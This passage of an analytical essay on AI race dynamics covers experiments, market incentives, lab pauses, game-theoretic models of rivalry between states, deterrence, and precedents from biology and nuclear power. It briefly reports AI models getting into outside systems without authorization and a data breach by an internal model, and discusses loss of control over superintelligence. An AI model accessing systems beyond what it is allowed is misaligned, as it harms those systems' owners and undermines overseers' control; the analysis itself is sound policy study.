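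Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. The main regression covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, who played unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels. In a version the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, people played unsafe 64% of the time.

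They then looked for other factors that might explain the choices, and found that the best predictor was the rival's previous move. In one of their simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played unsafe as after the rival played safe. Falling behind, which the paper's title emphasizes, also predicted unsafe play, but the evidence is weaker. The effect appeared mainly when both players had just played safe, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. The researchers had not registered these analyses in advance, so the findings are better treated as hypotheses for another experiment.

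When participants copied a rival's unsafe move, their behavior resembled the step-by-step cutting of precautions in the Armstrong model. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself made people less careful. A setback also hurt only the winner, so participants never faced the choice central to the forcing-case argument, in which one side's haste endangers everyone.

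### Whether markets reward safety

The models also leave out that caution can be profitable. A business that lets an AI agent work in its systems suffers if the agent deletes files or leaks data, so it has reason to pay for a reliable one. A developer whose product causes harm may have to pay damages and may lose customers who hear about the accident. Amodei's hope for a "race to the top" relies on pressures like these, and if they are strong enough, competition makes companies safer.

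A small change to the Armstrong model shows how strong these market pressures must be. Suppose that customers, courts and reputation offset a share v of the speed that a company loses through caution, so that its score is c − (1 − v)s. The runner-up must now give up more safety to close the same gap, so the leader can keep a safety level of D/(e(1 − v)). With a lead D of 0.2 and e at 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 without any offset. It rises to 0.4 if the market offsets half the lost speed, and to complete safety if the market offsets four fifths. Markets can therefore make a leader careful without offsetting the whole loss. If two companies are exactly level, however, anything less than a full offset leaves both with no safety.

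Customers also reduce the value of a head start if they readily switch to a better model that arrives later. This means a lower κ in Gan's model, where halving κ reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The objection is therefore serious, and its strength depends on which kinds of safety the market rewards.

Customers mainly reward the kinds of caution they can observe and benefit from. A company buying an office assistant will notice if it invents figures. The company is much less likely to notice whether the developer checked that the model could not help somebody else make a weapon, and most of the benefit of that check goes to strangers. Even a well-informed customer may prefer a slightly more useful product to one that is much less dangerous to other people.

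Liability is meant to close this gap by making the developer pay for harm to strangers, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If an accident did $400 billion of damage and the developer had $100 billion, the developer would pay at most a quarter of the cost, however strict the law. Liability and reputation therefore work better against frequent, moderate harm than against the rare disasters that concern advocates of global rules. They also depend on somebody tracing the harm to the developer, and in the Medicare breach, OpenAI held the evidence and was slow to find it.

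That breach involved an internal model, which had no customers who might object. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning by the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally. The market may thus encourage a company to make its products safe but give it little reason to do the same for the more capable models it is still training. The company still has a weak incentive to do so, because an internal accident can damage its reputation once it becomes public.

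### Testing and release dates

Much of the evidence that competition has reduced caution comes from anonymous employees and testers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days to examine new models. GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quoted a tester who thought the company should have been more cautious by then, not less. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cited sources who said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Shorter testing may be just as careful if developers have automated tests or learned which ones matter, but people involved also said that the testing had become less thorough.

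Another case from 2025 is clearer evidence of pressure on release dates than of any loss of safety. After Google launched Gemini 3 in November, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. The Independent's *OpenAI rushes out new AI model after 'code red' declared* (2025) relayed reports that the company would bring forward its next model, GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, a month after the previous update. OpenAI's executives denied that it was a response to Google and said they had worked on it for "many months", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

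Both accounts could be true, because a company can spend months on a model and still release it early. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*, some employees wanted a later date so they could improve the product. Nothing in these reports shows that OpenAI skipped a safety test to meet the date.

In 2026 OpenAI slowed down on its own, which the simplest race models do not predict. After the Hugging Face incident in July, the company halted reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks. In mid-August its largest planned runs of this kind were still on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking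 ability in the company's safety framework.

OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making the changes. It planned to monitor its models and raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This would take about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. A company that cared only about speed would not devote that much computing power to monitoring.

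The pause is still limited evidence that companies will restrain themselves. It followed an accident, and smaller training runs and product work continued. It also lasted only two weeks, compared with years of delay in Gan's model. Some people at OpenAI did not think such steps would be enough. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival required coordination to slow down.

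Companies have also held back finished models. In late September OpenAI canceled a release because of safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some feared executives would choose profit anyway. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

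The employees' fears are about what executives might do, so they are weaker evidence than a release that went ahead despite objections. But a company that withholds a model from the public is still competing, because it can use the model for its own research, including research on the next model. Some of the employees wanted companies to stop training new models, and Mills does not report that either company had agreed to do so.

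Governments can also change release dates, which makes the effect of the market harder to isolate. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its abilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, 2026. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their hacking abilities.

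## How rivalry between governments drives a race, and when it need not

Governments can slow AI companies down, as the US government did when it asked for time to assess GPT-5.6. But governments also compete with each other, so they have reasons to hurry that companies do not.

Two companies can both profit in a growing market, but states also seek relative power, because a state's safety depends on how strong it is compared with states that might attack or coerce it. If AI made the United States and China each twice as strong, neither would be better able to resist the other. AI's military uses make relative strength an urgent concern. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes a test in which 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System selected targets as efficiently as the 2,000-person team that did this work in the 2003 Iraq war.

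States can also keep bigger secrets than companies can. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons program in closed cities that most maps omitted, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. And if a rival breaks a treaty, a state must respond by itself or with its allies, because no higher authority enforces promises between states the way courts enforce contracts between companies.

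### Why precautions look like threats

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed the security dilemma, which begins when one state takes a step to protect itself, such as building more weapons. Its rival cannot be sure the step is defensive, so it feels less safe and arms itself too, which alarms the first state. Both can end up less secure even though neither wanted to attack.

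The problem is worse when tools for attack and defense look alike, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organization RAND. This is often true of AI. A model that finds software flaws can help a country repair its own systems or break into another's, and a data center looks much the same from outside whichever purpose it serves.

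Rivalry over AI is more dangerous between nuclear powers, which deter each other because each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. If the United States built an AI system that could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, China would lose confidence that its own weapons could survive a first strike, even if the United States wanted the system only for protection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports disagreement about whether AI could make such a system possible. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all valuable intellectual work. Even if he is right, a government that mistakenly feared a first strike could be quick to fire in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or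 missiles, so two governments can study the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

Public statements, like weapons, can make rival governments feel threatened. In 2024 Amodei wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He wanted to protect democracy, but Katzke and Futerman observe in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

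### The case for racing

Some people conclude from all this that their country should be the first to build AI much more capable than people. They assume that such AI is possible soon, that the first country to control it would gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate every other country), and that a hostile government is trying to build it or soon will. On these assumptions, a country that holds back risks its independence, and a rival's promise offers little protection because nobody can enforce it.

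Katzke and Futerman oppose racing but show how a rational government could still choose to race. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. Going ahead is then less dangerous, even though it puts human survival at risk.

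A lead could also give a country more time to work on safety. In the Armstrong model of competing AI teams, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing its place. One careful country with a long lead may therefore be safer than two evenly matched countries. A government can lengthen its lead by speeding up its own developers or slowing its rival's, and slowing the rival is one purpose of restrictions on chip exports.

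*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also describes an argument from advocates of racing that slowing down would slow safety research. They say researchers learn most about controlling powerful systems by studying the most capable ones available, and hope to use such systems as assistants. Advocates also say earlier development would bring medical and economic benefits sooner.

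This view has powerful supporters in the United States. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued the same year that the free world's survival would be at stake. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and in September 2026 Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has called for speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Altman and Amodei have both argued that democracies should develop such AI before authoritarian states do, although Amodei now wants a slower pace.

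These people have different aims. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general lead in technology, and Trump's slogan could describe either. A country can pursue a general lead through better chips, wider use of AI and specialized military systems.

### Why winning could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that they make racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished, by sabotage or even a limited military strike. The United States could avoid this danger in three ways:

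- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The project might stay secret. This is unlikely, because it would need enormous data centers, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that the United States would have no spare time for safety.

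Spying makes this worse. If Chinese spies can steal the model, the American lead disappears. If security is good enough to stop them, China has more reason to use force.

The next danger is loss of control, since a system able to overpower every army would also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that such a system would give a decisive advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Sudden improvement would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system.

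Even an AI system that obeyed its operators could end American democracy. The company, project leader or security officials in charge would gain power over their own country as well as foreign ones. A race would require them to work quickly and in secret, when the public would most need to know what they were doing.

The argument about war is the strongest of the three because it relies on little beyond what the racers already assume. It is less certain that the danger gives states reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, and would hold back if they expected their rivals to do so. Yet in their own example, it is reasonable for the United States to go ahead. Whether it should do so depends on whether American restraint would change what China does. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20%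 to 5%, holding back would be safer than going ahead with a 10% chance of losing control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument but also question whether the winner would dominate. A very advanced system might overwhelm today's AI but not a system one generation behind it. A country that falls behind can steal or distill the leader's model, or sabotage the leader's work, so it may never be far enough behind for the leader to gain a decisive advantage.

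They also dispute that racing helps safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much of their work is testing for danger, which is of little use if competition keeps developers from stopping when a test fails. Some remedies also depend on legislation and diplomacy, which do not speed up when AI development does.

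Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent their argument with a series of payoffs, in which each row changes one number:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a mutual race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

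The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, racing is still at least as good as restraint, whatever the rival does. Only the last row is an assurance game, in which a government does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same.

The conclusion therefore depends on the final change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because rivals could share safety research and reduce the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, but the order is itself a judgment. Someone who expects the winner to dominate permanently would put the value of racing alone back to 4, or raise it above 5. But the table may also understate the case against racing. The cut from 4 to 3 partly reflects the risk that the winner loses control of its system, but they leave aside the possibility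 that human extinction would be far worse than domination by a rival.

### Harmony, preemption, trust and subversion

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster must seem before a selfish state prefers to pause. In their model, two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Four quantities determine the outcome:

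- *The capability gap (Δ)* is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- *The winner's advantage (W)* runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- *The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C)* falls on both states, whoever causes it. A value of 1 means that the disaster is as bad as a safe win is good.
- *Technological uncertainty (σ)* reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead in capability is a less reliable guide to who will win.

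In the model, a state that pauses can still win, but more slowly, and its system is assumed to be completely safe. A state that races moves faster but has a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. The 15% is Roussel and colleagues' own estimate, which they made after reading surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

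Suppose that the two states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. Each has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time. The formulas then give these average payoffs:

| Cost of disaster (C) | Pause or race if the rival pauses | Pause or race if the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 or 0.57 | 0.06 or 0.28 | Preemption |
| 3 | 0.50 or 0.33 | −0.19 or −0.03 | Trust |
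| 10 | 0.50 or −0.53 | −1.04 or −1.08 | Harmony |

In *preemption*, each state races no matter what the other does, because it fears losing more than it fears a disaster. The numbers in the first row make this a prisoner's dilemma. In *trust*, each state does what it expects the other to do, as in the assurance game. In *harmony*, each state pauses even if the other races, because a second racer would make a disaster more likely.

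The fourth outcome, *subversion*, in which only the weaker state races, requires a gap between the two states. Suppose Δ is 0.2, so the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both make the same choice. Racing while the frontrunner pauses would raise that chance to 38%. If C is 2, the laggard races. The frontrunner still pauses, because it will probably win anyway and does not want to add a risk of its own.

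General formulas show where the outcomes change. Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, s the safety of a racing state (0.85 here) and B the gain from racing, which is (1 − s)/σ. A state pauses alongside a paused rival when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))r/(1 − s) − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)r/(1 − s) − 1.

Here e is the mathematical constant. For two evenly matched states, preemption applies before the first threshold, trust between the two thresholds, and harmony after the second.

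| Beliefs of two level states | Preemption ends at C = | Harmony begins at C = |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Greater uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

States can therefore leave preemption without becoming friendlier if they come to see a disaster as worse, victory as less valuable, or the outcome of a race as harder to predict. Greater uncertainty affects the second threshold especially strongly, because it makes cutting corners a less reliable way to gain an advantage. A breakthrough that made the path to superintelligence clear could return two cautious states to preemption.

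A threshold of 1.6 seems easy to reach for anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. It is less clear whether leaders believe the risk is anywhere near 15%. The model cannot easily represent a leader who considers racing both fast and nearly safe, because in the model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. If racing kept its full gain in speed but carried only a 1% risk, preemption would continue until C reached about 38. The assumption that a pause removes all danger also biases the model's results toward restraint.

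Roussel and colleagues think that governments are starting to see a potential AI disaster as more serious. They cite warnings from scientists, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments set up soon afterward. But the opinions of scientists and voters don't reliably show what governments believe. Some of the evidence is also out of date. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

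### A simpler model in which a rival's race is always contagious

Abraham and colleagues model each country as choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first country to build artificial general intelligence receives A and the other B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a less than even chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

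If a country accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is greater than c, the harm the danger does to each country, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as an assurance game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and a coordination game when c is 3.

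The RAND model has no equivalent of harmony. Once one country accelerates, both incur c in full, so the other gains no safety by holding back and may as well accelerate too. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a cautious state reduces the danger because it might win. The earlier example of ten developers suggests that reality is somewhere between the two models, since one careless developer creates much of the danger but each additional one adds to it.

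Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them succeeds. If q is the chance that this happens in a given round, two countries that must each commit to one pace throughout can both stay at the baseline when

[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] × q/(1 − q) < g,

where g is how much more a country earns per round from a shared baseline than from accelerating alone. With the numbers above and c at 1, g must exceed 0.11 when q is 10% and 1 when q is 50%. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as the goal comes closer, which is a reason to negotiate early. If accelerating is more profitable even in the meantime, g is negative and these everyday returns make restraint harder to sustain.

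Countries that can detect when the other accelerates have another option. Each can promise to keep to the baseline until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. This threat works best when success is still distant and both countries would gain more by staying at the baseline than by racing. A later RAND paper, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

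### When knowing a rival's position helps

Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams are very hostile, learning one another's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this effect depends on how far apart the rivals are in capability.

Two states that learn they are almost level have a strong reason to cut corners on safety, because a small gain in speed could decide the race. If they learn that the gap is wide, both have less reason to do so, because cutting corners would not help the state that is behind, and the leader is likely to win even if it is careful. A weak state that doesn't know how far behind it is may take risks in a race it has almost no chance of winning.

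The Armstrong model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck and use a number m, which they call decisiveness, to set how much it matters. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20. Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to change who wins.

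Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer on average. In an example with very hostile states, the race is safer when both know each other's capabilities as long as decisiveness (m) is below about 6. Above that, it is safer when each knows only its own. Luck matters little at that level, and rivals that learn they are close give up so much safety that the loss outweighs the safety gained when rivals learn they are far apart.

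In 1957, during the Cold War, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of this buildup, but in another case it sped up the race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, Americans learned that their rival was slightly ahead. They rushed to launch their own satellite and did so four months later.

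South Africa kept its nuclear weapons program secret in the 1970s and 1980s and did not provoke a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence for it. The missile case involved false information as well as secrecy, and its main danger was war rather than the kind of accident the model describes.

For AI, the model suggests that sharing information about capabilities is safest early on, when progress is unpredictable or one country is far ahead, and more dangerous when the countries are close and can see what remains to be done. But information about whether a rival is keeping a promise can reassure a government in an assurance game without revealing how close the rival is to success, although in practice inspectors may learn both.

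*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, concludes that making a technology safer may lead states to use it sooner or more widely, which offsets some or all of the benefit. Sharing safety methods is still worthwhile when they reduce the danger by more than the extra use increases it.

### Deterrence instead of agreement

A government that does not trust its rival's promises could threaten to disrupt any AI project that goes too far. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. If each country expects its rivals to sabotage an attempt to dominate them with AI, none has much reason to try.

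Like the penalties for cheating described earlier, the threat can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but it needs no treaty. The proposal also relies on the fear behind the security dilemma, since a country's alarm at its rival's project makes its threat believable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterrence but doubt it would last. Sabotage can interrupt work at a large data center but cannot stop the spread of better algorithms and chips, which may eventually allow dangerous work at smaller sites. Defenses may also improve until cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer work. That would leave only military force, which could start a nuclear war if used against a nuclear power.

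Another danger is misunderstanding, because each government must know what would provoke its rival and believe that the rival would act. During the Cold War, nuclear powers could at least count missiles and recognize a launch. But the most advanced AI changes every few months, and a government could mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance. Governments might also train AI systems to act against their rivals, which could make loss of control over AI more likely.

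Racing can also lead to sabotage and war, so these objections do not show that deterrence is worse. But making the threat stable would take much of the same negotiation as a limit on AI development, so deterrence is less of an alternative to agreement than it first appears. Governments would have to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and find some way to show that they were not running one.

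In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries develop, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This strategy doesn't require trusting the Chinese government, but it does nothing to make Chinese developers more careful.

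### One race, two or none

Most of the models above start with two states that both want to reach the same goal first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in such a race, because their governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers published many frontier models. They cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence about its investments showed it racing for artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China still did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

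Some evidence points the other way. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. One company's plan does not show what the Chinese government wants, but companies can race without their governments deciding to. A secret state program might also leave little public evidence, although its data centers would be hard to hide.

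Späth argues that the United States and China are in a different contest from other countries. Those two compete to build the best models, and he thinks first place could decide which of them dominates the world. Other countries, he argues, can get AI that is good enough for their needs without building frontier models, so they should concentrate on choosing suppliers and bargaining over terms. If he is right, an agreement to slow the race would need to include very few governments at first.

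Späth also describes a "rubber-band" effect, in which open models catch up with the leading ones within months. This weakens the case that finishing first would be decisive between the United States and China. A lead of a few months is decisive only if the leader can use it to gain a lasting advantage, such as military dominance or AI that improves itself faster than rivals can follow. Much of the dispute about whether there is a race to win is therefore about how quickly a country can turn better AI into power.

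Governments have to act before they know whether a rival is racing, so they can make two mistakes. If the United States races when China is not, it may persuade China to start. If it holds back while China races in secret, it may lose its lead. The harm from the second mistake depends on how soon the United States would notice and how quickly it could catch up.

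## What companies and scientists can agree without a treaty

Companies and researchers can restrain themselves before governments work out whether they are in a race. In two well-documented cases from the United States, molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, and nuclear utilities began inspecting one another's plants after an accident in 1979. Both efforts lasted, but each was backed by an agency with money or legal power, and neither group competed the way AI companies do.

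### The biologists' moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research in the United States, to write guidelines. No law required anyone to comply, but Berg later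 said that researchers did.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated risk. The NIH turned this principle into detailed guidelines in 1976, with two scales:

- *Physical containment* ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks, filtered air and showers for the staff.
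- *Biological containment* ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of bacteria, to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that no more than one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests to confirm this.

A researcher could trade one kind of protection for the other. For example, cloning random pieces of monkey DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The guidelines banned a few experiments outright, such as cloning the genes for the deadliest toxins.

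The guidelines had force because the NIH could withdraw its grants from researchers who broke them. Universities also had to set up committees to review experiments. Companies that took no federal money were exempt, though most said they would follow the rules anyway.

A race to clone the insulin gene soon tested the rules, which mostly held. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them by using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. A rival group at Harvard took its experiment to a high-containment military laboratory in England. The company Genentech and its partners avoided the strictest rules by building the human gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and they were the first to produce human insulin.

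This restraint was easier than it would be for AI. The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years because the danger turned out to be much smaller than scientists had feared. Nobody learned whether researchers would have accepted decades of strict limits. Berg also wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked at public institutions and could speak freely. He thought a similar agreement would be harder once many scientists worked for companies.

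### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it frightened the public and nearly bankrupted the plant's owner. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

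The institute sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to each plant about every two years. The team watches operators at work for roughly two weeks, and the institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities own together, requires membership in the institute and charges less for well-rated plants.

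Each utility had good reason to care about the others' plants. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. The Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor owner in the country to contribute if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. From 1988 the maximum contribution was $63 million per reactor, or about $7 billion across some 110 reactors.

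This shared bill gave operators a reason to watch a careless one among them. It did not make the careless operator itself much more careful, because that operator contributed the same amount as everyone else. The law turned part of an externality into a cost for people who could inspect the plant and pressure its managers.

Peer pressure was not always enough on its own. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent a damning letter to the utility's board, and the utility's top executives soon left. Rees argues that the institute could be effective because everyone knew the regulator could step in.

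The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so the improvement can't all be credited to the institute. Both the institute and the NRC also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through most of the steel in the reactor's lid.

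### How AI companies compare

| | Biologists, 1974–76 | Nuclear operators, from 1979 | Frontier AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | A small but growing set of laboratories | More than 50 utilities | A few leaders, mostly in two countries |
| What one accident would cost the others | Restrictive laws | New rules, a share of the bill | Political backlash, but perhaps also new customers |
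| Power behind the promise | NIH grants | NRC licenses and a shared insurer | Occasional government intervention |
| Rivalry | For scientific credit, then for products | Little, because most had regional monopolies | Intense |

AI companies easily meet the first condition. There are fewer of them than there were nuclear utilities, and their leaders know one another.

They meet the second only in part. Amodei writes that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got into outside systems without authorization, and Meta has also disclosed an incident. Politicians have responded by threatening the whole industry. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes legislators begging the Speaker of the House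 to keep Congress in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

But households in Pennsylvania could not switch to another reactor after Three Mile Island, whereas a business that loses faith in one AI model can switch to a competitor's the same day. An accident at one AI company may therefore help its competitors as well as hurt them. AI companies also have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's shared insurer, so one company does not pay for harm caused by another's carelessness.

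Amodei thinks hiring already gives companies a reason to care about their reputation for safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about how much recruits care. Even if the effect is as strong as Amodei says, it rewards only practices that researchers admire, and few recruits are likely to choose a company because it is falling behind its rivals.

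The biggest difference is in the last two rows. No agency backs AI companies' promises with the power to withhold funding, as the NIH does, or licenses, as the NRC does, although the US government has intervened over particular models. The companies are also competing for enormous rewards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that a leaked Anthropic prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

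### The Seoul promises and their exceptions

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to set a threshold for intolerable severe risk and, before the next summit in February 2025, to publish a framework for staying below it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that threshold.

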